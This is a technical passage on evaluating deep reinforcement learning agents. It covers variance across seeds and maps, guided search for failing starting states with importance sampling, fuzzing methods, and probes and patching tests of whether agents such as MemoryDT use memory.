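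The interquartile mean and the performance profile are both computed from one score per training run and task. In the Atari study, each score was the average return over 100 evaluation episodes, which hides any difference between starting states. Suppose ten training runs each produce an agent that always fails from one of 64 starting states and succeeds from the rest. All ten score 0.984, so the interquartile mean is 0.984 and the profile drops from 1 to 0 at that score. Ten agents that fail at random in 1.6% of their episodes would produce almost the same results.

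Applying the interquartile mean to starting states instead of runs would be worse, because it would discard the 16 lowest rows, including the failing one, and report a perfect 1.00. A performance profile over starting states would at least show that one of them scores zero, but only as a 1.6% dip in the plot.

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the related and common practice of reporting a confidence interval for the interquartile mean as if it showed how much the runs differ. The interval shows only how precisely researchers know the average, and it shrinks as they add runs, however different those runs are. On one task, about 30% of the PPO runs failed, yet the range of one standard deviation around the mean did not reach the failed runs' scores. Tanaka and Mahmood propose reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile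 of runs. This describes differences between training seeds better, but each run's score is still an average over episodes. Applied to 64 starting states, the range would exclude roughly the three lowest-scoring states.

### How much of a result is noise

Reveron-Fonseca's single-author preprint of October 2026, which also contains the clock experiments, separates the sources of variation that such averages mix together. It covers 30 training seeds for each of two kinds of agent, tested on 64 maps, with three extra evaluations of every trained network. The statistical model for one episode is

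outcome = overall mean + seed effect + map effect + seed × map effect + noise.

The seed effect is how much better or worse one trained agent is overall, and the map effect is how much easier or harder a map is for all agents. The seed × map effect captures maps that are unusually hard for one particular agent. Evaluation noise is the variation that remains when the same network replays the same map with new random numbers. The estimates for the small memory-free network were as follows.

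| Source | Variance | Standard deviation, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.0032 | 6 |
| Map | 0.0911 | 30 |
| Seed × map | 0.0184 | 14 |
| Evaluation noise, one episode | 0.1313 | 36 |

Results varied far more between maps than between seeds, so an average over maps discards most of the systematic variation. A large map effect can mean that some maps are hard for any agent with such a narrow view, or that all the agents share a gap. The seed × map effect is closer to what this kind of evaluation is meant to detect, because it shows that agents from different seeds have trouble with different maps. Neither number identifies which maps are involved. The model also applies the same noise level to every map, although an agent that always fails on a map has no variation in its results there.

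Averaging the final success rate over 64 maps removes much of the noise. Evaluation noise still accounted for 37% of the variance in scores between memory-free agents and 16% between LSTM agents, so most of the variance between trained LSTM agents came from real differences in their success rates.

The results were very different for a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had "acquired" the task. A run passed if its success rate on 32 validation maps reached a threshold, normally 75%, at two checkpoints in a row. Of the 30 LSTM runs, 26 passed. When Reveron-Fonseca replayed the saved checkpoints with new random numbers, the verdict changed for 8 of the 30. An estimated 76% of the variation in verdicts was evaluation noise, and the data are compatible with no real difference between seeds.

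A threshold magnifies noise in this way when many agents score close to it. One evaluation on 32 maps has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, according to the noise estimate for the final LSTM agents. An agent with a true average of 78% would therefore score below 75% in roughly a quarter of evaluations.

The best way to reduce the uncertainty depends on the source of the variation. To detect a difference of 10 percentage points in final success between the two kinds of agent, an experimenter would need 11 seeds per kind, or 9 with three evaluations of each agent. To detect the same difference in the share of runs that pass the verdict, the experimenter would need 93 seeds per kind, or 46 with three evaluations. Neither more seeds nor more evaluations would help much with conclusions about new maps. For the memory-free network, the choice of 64 maps alone contributes an uncertainty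 of about ±7 points, which only more maps can reduce. Other tasks and agents would need their own estimates.

### Comparing agents from the same starting states

Running two agents from the same starting states removes one source of noise from their comparison, because neither can benefit from an easier set. It also shows whether they succeed from the same states. Tu (2026) used this design in *Externalise the Memory*, running every version of a system from the same 100 starting configurations. In this system, a vision-language model chooses where a simulated robot arm should move to reach a cube, and in some tests the model can retrieve notes and images from earlier attempts.

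With identical network weights, the arm reached the cube in 15 of 100 episodes without retrieval and in 49 with it. Tu also reports that the arm succeeded with retrieval in 44 episodes where it failed without it. It therefore succeeded both ways in 5 episodes, only without retrieval in 10, and neither way in 41.

| | Success without retrieval | Failure without retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Success with retrieval | 5 | 44 |
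| Failure with retrieval | 10 | 41 |

McNemar's test, the standard test for such paired results, excludes the 46 episodes where both versions had the same outcome. If retrieval made no difference, the other 54 should split about evenly, so a split of 44 to 10 is strong evidence of an effect. The table, unlike the totals, also shows that the improvement was not uniform, since the version without retrieval succeeded in ten episodes where the version with retrieval failed.

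Tu compared the version with retrieval to four trained versions without it, which succeeded in 15, 19, 25 and 26 of the 100 episodes. In 29 episodes, only the version with retrieval succeeded, and Tu calls these episodes memory-dependent. But each version ran only once from each configuration. If all configurations were equally difficult and all outcomes independent, about 19 such episodes would be expected by chance. Tu also found that in the 29 configurations the arm started no further from the cube than in the others and was not in unusual positions. Some of the 29 probably do depend on retrieval, but there isn't enough data to tell which.

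The experiment also shows how hard it is to be sure that two episodes began in the same state. The random seeds and the position of the stationary arm matched in all 100 episodes. The first recorded position of the moving arm matched in only one episode, because recording began after the arm had started to move. Tu had decided beforehand to use an unpaired test if this check failed, and that test gave a similarly clear result.

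The simulator also reset itself after 24 seconds without notifying the program that ran the episodes. Some long episodes therefore continued from a new configuration, and a success after the reset is not evidence that the agent can succeed from the original one. Excluding those successes lowers the total from 15 to 12 without retrieval and from 49 to 48 with it. The effect of retrieval hardly changes, but three of the successes without retrieval had been counted in the wrong row.

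Tu later ran four more versions with retrieval from the same 100 configurations, and each version succeeded in 48 to 55 episodes. With the earlier results, every configuration now has five runs with retrieval and four without. A configuration where all five runs with retrieval succeeded and all four without it failed would be a much better candidate for a starting state that requires memory, and a good place to run new episodes.

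## Finding failing starting states when there are too many to test

An evaluator can't list all the starting states when each one is the pose of a simulated humanoid or the shape of a racetrack. The evaluator can sample them at random, but rare failures take many episodes to find. If an agent fails in a fraction p of episodes, the evaluator needs about 3/p random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

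For one task in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained agents to keep a humanoid standing, with each episode beginning in a different pose. After almost 300,000 training episodes, the median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. An evaluator would need about 330,000 random episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall, which is more episodes than the agent was trained on.

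### Predicting failure from weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues guide the search with a failure predictor, a network that estimates the probability f(s) that the agent fails from starting state s. They train it on episodes from earlier versions of the agent, which failed far more often and whose episodes are already in the training log. Using the finished agent's episodes would be impractical, because the predictor needs many failures to learn from and each one takes 110,000 episodes to find. For each logged episode, the predictor receives the starting state and how far training had progressed (plus the amount of exploration noise, for the humanoid) and learns to predict whether the agent failed. They left out the earliest part of training, when the agent failed very frequently, and kept the last 200,000 episodes for the humanoid.

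To find a failure, they draw 10,000 poses from the start distribution, score them all with the predictor and run the agent once from the pose with the highest score. If the agent stays up, they draw 10,000 new poses and try again. Scoring a pose takes very little computation compared with simulating an episode. Drawing new poses each time is safer than rerunning the most dangerous one because the predictor is imperfect. Rerunning would be the fastest method with a perfect predictor, but an imperfect one could give the highest score to a pose the agent handles well, and every run would then start from that pose.

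The predictor typically overestimates the risk of failure because it learned from weaker agents. This does no harm if it overestimates by a similar factor everywhere, since the search only uses the predictions to rank starting states.

The other task was driving in a simulator, where the starting state is the shape of the track and any collision with a wall is a failure. The table shows the expected number of episodes to find one failure, as the median over five agents with the range in brackets.

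| Task | Random testing | Replaying training failures | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | found none | 5 (3 to 11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) | 10,000 (9,000 to 220,000) | 33 (19 to 56) |

For the humanoid, the median search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. The number of poses scored per attempt mattered much less than having a predictor. Scoring 1,000 poses instead of 10,000 raised the median number of episodes needed to 173, and scoring 100,000 lowered it to 11.

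Finding each failure takes 33 episodes, so the agent still stays up in about 97% of the episodes that the predictor selects. A fall may therefore be due to chance, and the evaluator should rerun the agent from the same starting pose before reporting a gap.

A simpler method is to replay past failures by running the finished agent from the starting states where it failed during training, most recent first. For the median humanoid agent, this took one-eleventh as many episodes to find a failure as random testing. But an agent can learn to handle the exact starting states it trained on and still fail from others. One of the five humanoid agents passed every replayed start, so Uesato and colleagues had to use random testing, and the expected number of episodes needed to find a failure rose to 220,000. The driving agents had trained on deliberately harder tracks. Fewer than 20 of those tracks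 could occur in the test, and none of them produced a crash.

### Estimating the failure rate without bias

A search that favours dangerous starting states finds failures more often than a user would see them. Importance sampling corrects for this. If the evaluator draws starting states with probabilities q(s) instead of μ(s), the estimate of the overall failure rate from n episodes is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ C · μ(s)/q(s),

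where C is 1 if the episode fails and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is the true rate p for any q that gives some probability to every starting state from which the agent can fail.

The choice of q affects how noisy the estimate is. If F(s) is the true failure probability, a single episode contributes a variance of Σ μ(s)²F(s)/q(s) − p², which is smallest when q(s) is proportional to μ(s)√F(s). If F is above zero everywhere, sampling in proportion to μ(s)F(s) gives a variance of p − p², the same as random testing. It visits the safer starting states so rarely that each failure there receives a very large weight, which cancels the benefit of sampling the riskier states more often.

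Since F is unknown, Uesato and colleagues use the predictor's f instead. They draw starting states from μ, keeping each with probability √f(s), until they keep one. They then run the agent from that state and weight any failure by Z/√f(s), where Z is the average of √f over μ. Computing Z requires many predictions but no episodes.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely starting states. The agent fails 25% of the time from ten of them and 0.01% of the time from the other 990, and the predictor is accurate. The true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.25 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 0.0026. The square roots of the two failure probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01, so Z is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0149. The ten hard states receive 0.005/0.0149, or about 34%, of the episodes, compared with 1% under uniform sampling.

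In 1,000 episodes, the agent starts from a hard state about 336 times and fails about 84 times. Each failure has a weight of 0.0149/0.5 = 0.0298, so together they add 84 × 0.0298/1,000, or 0.0025, to the estimate. A failure from one of the other 990 states has a weight of 1.49, but fewer than one run in ten would include one. On average, these failures add the missing 0.0001. Random testing would need about 12 times as many episodes for the same precision.

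Uesato and colleagues counted how many episodes each method needed for its estimate to be within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time. In driving, the predictor-guided estimate needed 750 episodes and random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, they needed 15,000 and 510,000.

They also tried to find the most reliable of 50 humanoid agents saved at different points in training. Random testing could not rank 36 of them because those agents never failed during the evaluation. With the predictor-guided estimates, they quickly identified the weak agents and chose one that was more than three times as reliable. Choosing the last agent would not have worked, since reliability did not improve steadily during training.

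### When the final agent fails somewhere new

The predictor is useful only if the final agent tends to fail where weaker versions did. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked this by running finished agents from the starting states in their training logs. The agents had to park a car, keep a humanoid upright or drive around a track in the DonkeyCar simulator.

In a rerun of 4,547 logged episodes from the parking task, the finished agent passed 71 that the log recorded as failures, roughly three fifths of all logged failures, and failed 20 that the log recorded as passes. For the humanoid, 439 failures became passes and 406 passes became failures. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because each label comes from a single run. Even so, an evaluator who relied on the log to identify the current agent's failures would be wrong about many of them.

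Xu and colleagues trained a simple predictor from the testing tool INDAGO on the old outcomes in the logs and tested it on the new ones. Given one starting state where the finished agent failed and one where it passed, the predictor scored the failing one higher 68% to 71% of the time, depending on the task. Guessing would give 50%. The assumption therefore tends to hold, which is enough to speed up a search but not to show that a low-scoring starting state is safe.

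If an agent develops a new kind of failure late in training, the predictor gives the affected starting states low scores, so the search avoids them and may do worse than random testing. The importance-sampling estimate remains correct on average, but it will often be too low. In the example with 1,000 starting states, if the agent also always fails from one of the 990 that the predictor scores as safe, the true failure rate rises to 0.0036. With 1,000 episodes, the evaluator has a 51% chance of never running that state, which leaves the estimate near 0.0026. If the evaluator does run it, each failure raises the estimate by 0.0015.

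Uesato and colleagues reduce this risk for the humanoid with a predictor that compares each new pose with similar poses in the log. When none is close, its estimate moves towards 0.5, so the search doesn't ignore unfamiliar poses. They also suggest running random testing alongside the guided estimate and using the random result if it includes several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but doesn't help when the unexpected failures are too rare for random testing to find.

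Their results suggest that the predictor covered the important failures well, because otherwise the guided estimates would have varied much more. But they could check the accuracy of those estimates only by comparing them with 20 million random humanoid episodes. An evaluator who uses a predictor to avoid running that many episodes can't make this comparison. As a precaution that takes fewer episodes, the evaluator can start some tests from random or evenly spread states.

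### Searching without a record of failures

Without a useful training log, a search needs another sign that the agent is close to failing. Many methods use the return, assuming that starting states with low returns lie near failing ones. This assumption often fails for near-optimal agents. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, every successful episode earns 500, so the return doesn't show which successes came close to failure.

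*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) compared search methods on agents that failed in fewer than 0.5% of random episodes. MDPFuzz and CureFuzz use fuzzing, a software-testing technique that here means repeatedly making small changes to starting states and keeping the promising ones. Both use the return as a guide, and CureFuzz also favours situations that are new to it.

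Lin and colleagues' own method, prior random testing, does not use the return. A person first specifies which values of each feature should make the task hardest, such as a high initial speed. The method then places each new test in a large gap between earlier tests, giving priority to the hard values. The table shows the average number of episodes before the first failure, excluding the 2,000 successful episodes given to each fuzzer as preparation.

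| Task | Random testing | Prior random testing | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 492 | 63 | 2,341 | 2,183 |
| Lunar Lander | 533 | 70 | 616 | 614 |
| Mountain Car | 2,177 | 444 | 96 | 1,502 |
| Humanoid | 1,261 | 525 | 1,268 | 1,117 |

In Cart Pole, the fuzzers needed more than four times as many episodes as random testing. In Mountain Car, where a weak car must build up speed to climb a hill, successful starts with low returns surrounded the failing ones, and MDPFuzz needed the fewest episodes. Prior random testing needed more because Lin and colleagues expected failures in the middle of the range, but most were off to one side. It still found a failure faster than MDPFuzz, in 2.2 seconds rather than 4.7, because choosing each test takes it very little computation. For the humanoid, prior random testing's advantage over CureFuzz was not statistically significant.

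Most failures in the three simpler tasks formed compact regions, often in the same places for agents trained with different algorithms. Others were isolated points, which earlier random testing could find only by covering the starting states evenly.

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzers with random testing, giving each 12 hours to find as many crashes as possible. On BipedalWalker, a two-legged walking task, MDPFuzz found the most crashes (11,945) and random testing came second (8,026). Random testing did well partly because it spends no time choosing its tests. QDFuzz, which searches for failures with different behaviour, crashed the agent in 5.6% of its episodes, compared with 1.8% for random testing, but it completed fewer than a third as many episodes. If each episode needs a real robot or a slow simulator,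 the crash rate per episode matters more than the number of crashes per hour.

In the driving simulator CARLA, MDPFuzz found an average of 291 crashes and random testing found 157, although MDPFuzz's results varied greatly between repetitions. The methods rarely found crashes from the same initial inputs, so combining them should reveal more of what an agent has not learned than running one for longer.

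Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a second, independently trained policy succeeded from the same starting state. This excludes impossible tasks, but it also excludes solvable tasks that both policies fail.

Methods that modify known failures work best when similar starting states have similar outcomes. In MiniGrid Memory, swapping the objects at the junction reverses the correct turn, so the agent may fail from one starting state and succeed from its nearest neighbour. To find workarounds such as MemoryDT's look back, the search would have to target wasted steps instead of failed episodes.

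### Predicting how an episode will unfold

A basic failure predictor learns only from the starting state and outcome of each episode in the training log. DreamTest, a method by Xu and colleagues, also learns from every step in between. It trains a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will do and how the environment will respond. It simulates several episodes in this model from each candidate starting state, and the evaluator then runs the real agent from the candidates that seem most likely to lead to failure.

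With 50 real episodes per search, the best version of DreamTest found an average of 14.5 new failures in parking, 21.5 for the humanoid and 12.2 in DonkeyCar. Among competing methods that also used a learned predictor, the best found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8. The difference for the humanoid was not statistically significant, probably because the initial pose largely determines whether the humanoid stays balanced. Random testing averaged fewer than one failure in each of parking and DonkeyCar.

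These searches can easily report the same failure many times. Xu and colleagues combined DreamTest with a genetic algorithm that modifies failures from the training log. In DonkeyCar, the combination produced 36.8 failures per search, but 33.0 of them were exact copies of failures in the log. The researchers found three times as many new failures when they just ranked 3,000 fresh tracks.

*Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) describes an earlier search method that uses a learned model, and tests it on Atari games and a driving simulator. The model generates images of possible situations, and the search adjusts them towards a chosen target, such as very low expected reward. An image found this way may show a situation that cannot occur at the start of an episode, so the evaluator has to recreate the situation in the environment before counting it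 as a failing starting state.

### Disturbances and robot policies

Adaptive stress testing looks for events during an episode that make the agent fail, such as sensor errors or the movements of other vehicles. A reinforcement learning algorithm or a tree search chooses these events, earning reward for causing a failure and losing reward for choosing unlikely events. The failures it finds are plausible but may depend on these events, so the evaluator should rerun the agent without them before attributing a failure to the starting state.

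In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, Landeg and Tambe (2026) added a small model to three existing robot policies to predict failure during an episode, and trained it on the policies' own episodes. When the predicted risk becomes too high, the robot retraces its recent arm movements and tries again. On LIBERO-Long, the hardest of four simulated task sets for these policies, this raised the success rate of SmolVLA, a compact robot policy, from 61.0% to 68.4%.

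A predictor of this kind could also help find failing starts. During training, every frame, including the first, is labeled with its episode's final outcome. The prediction at the first frame therefore estimates the risk of failure from that starting state, and an evaluator could use it to rank starting states that the robot has not yet tried. Its accuracy that early in the episode would need testing.

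*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a method that learns from successful episodes alone. It raises an alarm only when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its choice of actions is also unusually uncertain. It would therefore miss an agent that confidently makes the wrong turn in a familiar maze, which is how a partial solution can fail.

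### From a list of failures to a condition

A search may return hundreds of failures with only a few causes. Researchers usually group them by clustering, which automatically puts similar cases together. They can cluster the starting states to see where the agent fails, or the recorded episodes to see how. Kang and colleagues examined examples from two clusters of BipedalWalker episodes. In one, the robot lost its footing at low speed and fell forwards, and in the other it fell backwards.

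The number of clusters depends partly on the method, so Xu and colleagues repeated their analysis with every number of clusters from 2 to 40. They clustered the car's path in the parking task, the height of the torso for the humanoid and the distance from the centre of the road in DonkeyCar. DreamTest usually covered more clusters than the other methods, but with the genetic algorithm in DonkeyCar it covered only 1.1 clusters on average.

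To identify the condition under which the agent fails, the evaluator has to compare the features of failing and passing starting states, because clusters of similar episodes don't identify it. Suppose a search in a larger version of MiniGrid Memory finds 40 failures, 30 of them on a grey floor. If three quarters of the passing episodes in the same search also had a grey floor, the colour is probably irrelevant. Passing episodes from elsewhere would be a poor comparison, because the search may have tested grey floors disproportionately often.

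Checking one feature at a time can also miss the condition that causes failures. In MiniGrid Memory, an agent that never turns left fails when the cue and the object on the left are both keys or both balls. If all four starting states are equally common, half of the failures have a key as the cue and half have a key on the left, and the same is true of the successes. Failures can therefore be distinguished from successes only by looking at both features together. A decision tree that chooses one feature at each step may miss the condition for the same reason.

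A proposed condition needs testing on new episodes because the evaluator chose it to fit failures already found. The evaluator can draw new starting states that meet the condition, in proportion to their usual probabilities, and measure the agent's success rate. Changing one feature at a time then shows which parts of the condition matter. If the agent still fails after the floor colour changes but succeeds after the objects at the junction swap places, the condition should include the arrangement of the objects but not the colour. The evaluator can also estimate, without running the agent, how often the condition occurs under the start distribution.

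## Testing whether the agent uses its memory

After identifying the condition under which an agent fails, an evaluator still has to find out why. In a memory task, the agent may never have stored the cue, may have lost it before it was needed, or may still hold it but fail to act on it. The evaluator also needs to check agents that succeed, because they may rely on a workaround instead of memory.

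### When success requires memory

If two histories lead to the same observation but call for different actions, an agent that acts well after both must hold something different in memory, because only its memory can distinguish the two cases. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a theorem in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*. Their agents face several "domains", versions of an environment that differ in some hidden way for the whole episode. The domain is therefore a hidden part of the starting state.

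The theorem makes several assumptions about a pair of domains. The agent uses one policy for both, which depends only on its memory and a stated goal. A given observed transition earns the same reward in both domains. Any policy close enough to optimal reaches a shared state, the bottleneck, with probability at least ρ in each domain. No action at the bottleneck is good in both domains, and in each domain every good action is worth at least g more than any action that isn't good, assuming optimal play afterwards. Finally, the agent's shortfall is at most ε in each domain, not just on average.

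A bad action at the bottleneck costs at least g, discounted by γᵗ if the agent arrives at step t. The total loss is at most ε, so the probability of a bad action at the bottleneck is at most

η = ε/(ργᵗg).

The policy thus picks one of the first domain's good actions with probability at least 1 − η₁ in the first domain and at most η₂ in the second. Since the policy acts on memory, the distributions of memory contents in the two domains must differ by a total variation distance of at least 1 − η₁ − η₂. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The lower bound is positive if ε is below ½ργᵀg, where T is the latest possible arrival step.

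g can be small even where failure loses a lot of reward, because it is calculated as if the agent corrects its mistake. In MiniGrid Memory, an agent that turns the wrong way at the junction can turn back, which wastes two steps. Two of the starting states have the key on the left and the ball on the right, but different cues. If the agent's memory is the same for both cues when it reaches the junction, it turns left equally often for both, although left is correct for only one. It must therefore waste at least one step on average from at least one of the two states. An agent that wastes less than one step on average from each state must remember something about the cue.

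With four equally likely starting states, a mean waste below a quarter of a step guarantees this. Under the 245-step limit, that means a mean return within 0.0009 of the best possible. MemoryDT, which looks back at the cue in one starting state, has a mean waste of half a step, so its return alone doesn't show whether it uses its memory at the junction. When the key is on the left, it first turns right there for both cues. The cue is still out of view after that turn, but MemoryDT then steps forward if the cue was a ball and turns again if it was a key, which it could not do without information about the cue.

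By the theorem, good performance in both domains implies different memory contents, but an agent can have different memory contents and still act badly. If a transformer's context window still contains the cue, the contents differ automatically, whatever the network does with them.

Yamin and colleagues tested their ideas in ForkWorld, a T-maze in which one domain swaps the effects of "up" and "down". The agent sees its position and which arm it should reach, but not the domain. Nothing in the corridor reveals the domain, so the agent has to step into an arm, observe which way it moved and turn back if necessary. Over eight training seeds, a network without memory reached the correct end in 19% of episodes. Sticking to either action would have achieved 50%, but the network often lingered around the fork until time ran out. Two recurrent networks reached the correct end in 75% and 78% of episodes,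 and a network that saw its last three observations and actions did so in 88%.

The results for separate conditions reveal gaps that an average hides. The recurrent network without past actions as input had a success rate of 1.00 when the target was up and the controls were swapped, but only 0.62 in both conditions with the target down. The standard errors match those expected if each trained agent either always or never succeeded in a given condition. If so, at least three of the eight agents always succeeded in one condition and always failed in another.

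### Changing the cue, the memory, the delay and the view

The simplest behavioural test changes only the cue. In MiniGrid Memory, the evaluator runs the agent once with a key cue and once with a ball cue, keeping the arrangement at the junction and the random numbers for action sampling the same. If the agent turns the same way both times, the cue doesn't affect the turn. A different turn shows that the cue has an effect, but not necessarily through memory, since the agent may have gone back to look at the cue again. The evaluator should repeat the test for each arrangement, because an agent that is right in three of the four starting states changes its turn for one arrangement but not the other.

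To test the memory, the evaluator can pause a recurrent agent halfway down the corridor and set its hidden state to zero. An agent that depended on the stored cue then has to guess, which gives 50% success with two equally likely cues. But the reset also erases anything else the state held, such as how long the episode has lasted. Episodes also usually start with a hidden state of zero, so the agent may act as if the episode had just begun. A success rate well below 50% would suggest that the reset disrupted more than the agent's memory of the cue.

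Swapping two memories avoids most of these problems. The evaluator runs one episode with each cue, pauses both at the same square and step, and exchanges the hidden states. If those states carry the cue, the agent makes the turn that was right in the other episode, and its success rate falls from 100% to 0%. If success stays at 100%, the agent must be getting the cue from somewhere else. With a transformer, the evaluator can edit the old observation in the context window instead.

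Lengthening the delay shows how long the memory lasts. In a corridor long enough to push the cue out of its nine-step context window, MemoryDT should drop to chance unless it looks back. An agent that still succeeds may be storing the cue in its own behaviour, for example by taking a different harmless action after each cue and reading that action from its recent history. If performance drops, the agent may have lost the cue, or it may cope badly with a corridor longer than any it has seen. A second run in the same corridor with the cue visible throughout separates these two explanations. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* reports that in its Endless T-Maze, LSTM agents trained on corridors of random length up to five squares had partial success in corridors of ten, while agents with other kinds of memory did not generalise to longer corridors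 in this way.

An evaluator can test whether an agent looks back at the cue instead of remembering it by hiding the cue from its observations as soon as it sets off. This changes the environment less than adding a wall and doesn't affect agents that rely on memory. MemoryDT would normally see the cue again after its second right turn. If it still turned right once more and walked to the key with the cue hidden, the second look would have been an unnecessary habit. A more telling test replaces the cue, a key, with a ball while the agent is facing away. The agent would then go to the ball if it relied on the second look and to the key if it relied on memory.

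### A clock in place of a memory

Memory can also improve an agent's score without storing any observation. Reveron-Fonseca tested for this in the clock experiments by giving a memory-free network the current time step.

In the first experiment, the LSTM beat a small memory-free network on 29 of 30 training seeds and tied on the other, so its 25-point lead was real. But the LSTM had almost four times as many weights and could count steps. The second experiment used new training seeds, 64 new maps, and 300,000 training steps instead of 200,000. This time the LSTM led the small memory-free network by 34 points, but it led a memory-free network of its own size that received the time step by only 3.3 points (95% interval 0.9 to 6.0). Before the experiment, Reveron-Fonseca had set 15 points as the smallest lead that would support a claim about memory.

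On the ten seeds that all the agents shared, extra size accounted for 9% of the 34 points and the time step for 78%, which leaves 13% for everything else the LSTM did. Size hardly mattered once a network had the time step. The small network with the time step reached 90.7% using a quarter of the LSTM's weights.

A control network that received the time step and its last four observations reached only 74.2%, while a similar-sized network that received the time step and a single observation reached 91.7%. The first network had strictly more information, so missing information can't explain its lower score. Because more inputs can make a task harder to learn, a weak memory-free baseline does not prove that the task needs memory.

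The LSTM agents that scored 67.0% without a hidden state had also trained without one, so their score shows how well the architecture can learn to do without memory. To find out what a trained agent relies on, the evaluator has to erase or swap its memory after training.

In MiniGrid Memory, the time step carries no information about the cue, so a memory-free agent that knows the time step but can't see the cue from the junction should choose the correct object in only half of episodes. If it did better, the evaluator would know that the agent was getting information about the cue in some other way, such as by seeing it a second time.

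### Reading the memory with a probe

Unlike behavioural tests, a linear probe examines the network's internal activations. The evaluator records these activations at some point in many episodes and trains a simple model, often logistic regression, to predict a fact such as the cue from a weighted sum of them. If the probe is accurate on episodes it was not trained on, the information is present in a form that later layers could easily extract.

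In ForkWorld, Yamin and colleagues trained probes on the agent's state at the fork to predict whether the controls were swapped. On the first visit, the probes were at chance (48% accuracy for every agent), as expected, because no agent had any evidence yet. On later visits, after the agent had tried an arm, accuracy rose to 97–100% for the agents with memory and stayed near chance, at 50%, for the agent without memory.

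The agent cannot meet the theorem's conditions on the first visit, because they compare it with a policy that is optimal for a known domain, and an agent that doesn't know the domain must sometimes step the wrong way. The probe results are therefore consistent with the idea behind the theorem but don't test its exact conditions.

A probe can find information in a network's state even if training did not teach the network to store it. Reveron-Fonseca predicted the time step from the LSTM's state and obtained an R² of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The same network already gave 0.52 at its random initial weights, so training does not account for all of the 0.84. A recurrent state drifts as inputs arrive, so it carries some information about the time step whether or not the agent needs it. Training raised the R² for 19 of the 20 seeds.

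A successful probe also doesn't show that the policy uses the information the probe reads. Reveron-Fonseca makes this point and tests the use separately, by giving the time step to networks without memory. The test shows that knowing the time is enough to explain most of the improvement, but it doesn't directly show that the LSTM's policy uses its internal clock. Showing that would require changing the clock inside the trained network and watching its actions.

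A probe can also fail when the agent has stored everything it needs. In Bloom's version of MiniGrid Memory, the agent sees the cue and both junction objects from its first square, so it could work out the correct turn immediately and remember only "left" or "right". Each turn is correct for a key cue under one arrangement of the junction objects and for a ball cue under the other, so a probe for the cue would score 50% on this memory. The evaluator could detect the memory by probing for the correct turn, or by training the cue probe on one arrangement at a time.

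For partial solutions, the evaluator should also report the probe's accuracy for each starting state, because different failures can give the same overall accuracy. Suppose a network's memory looks the same after two of the four starting states, which have the same arrangement but different cues. The probe would be at chance for those two states and could be perfect for the other two, giving an overall accuracy of 75%. A memory that is equally unclear about the cue after every starting state could also give 75%.

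### MemoryDT's cue feature

To show that a network uses a piece of information, a researcher has to change that information and see whether the network's behaviour changes. *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* does this for the cue.

MemoryDT represents each observation as a sum of learned vectors, one for each object or colour at each position in view. The researchers took the vectors for keys and balls at positions where the agent might see the cue and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first direction explained 60% of the variation and separated keys from balls at all these positions. The network had therefore learned something close to a general feature for whether the cue is a key or a ball, even though a key in one square and a key in another are unrelated inputs.

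To test whether MemoryDT relies on this feature, the researchers left the real cue in the first observation and added two decoys, which were copies of the other object placed where the cue appears in other views. This combination never occurs in the task. They measured the difference between the network's scores (logits) for turning left and turning right at the junction. In most cases, the two decoys together shifted this difference 80% to 90% as much as changing the real cue did. A single decoy had less predictable effects. In one case, a decoy at one position produced 43% of the combined effect and a decoy at the other position only 3%.

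The researchers also changed the feature directly, without adding any objects, and found a very similar relation between the strength of the feature and the preferred turn. This is fairly good evidence that the decoys did not work through some other part of the representation. The same decoys also worked on a second network trained on the same recordings.

The feature had a clear effect, but reversing it did not always reverse the turn. It did not when the key was on the left, the ball was on the right and the reward-to-go was 0.892, the same arrangement in which MemoryDT looks back.

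### Patching the exceptional start

Activation patching tests where in a network a piece of information matters. The researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as the cue, copies the internal numbers at one place from one run into the other, and checks how far the output moves. If d is the difference between the left and right logits, the restored share is

(d_patched − d_corrupt)/(d_clean − d_corrupt),

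where "clean" and "corrupt" refer to the two original runs. A value near 1 means that the copied numbers carry almost all of the information responsible for the difference. A value near 0 means that they make no difference at that point.

In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, Bloom applied this to the starting state where MemoryDT looks back. With the original key cue, d was −0.066, so the network had almost no preference between left and right. Changing the cue to a ball moved d to −8.275, a very strong preference for turning right. Patching individual places in the network showed that the cue information passes early on from the first observation to the one at the junction, where the network chooses its turn.

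Bloom gives the reward-to-go in this test as 0, but it was probably about 0.9. According to the same post, MemoryDT usually turns right in this starting state when the reward-to-go is 0, and its choice is uncertain only near 0.9. After the change to a ball cue, turning right is also the correct choice, so a high reward-to-go should produce it too. The post then compares the two reward settings with the key cue and gives −0.066 for a reward-to-go of 0 and −5.096 for 0.90, but these labels also make sense only if they are swapped.

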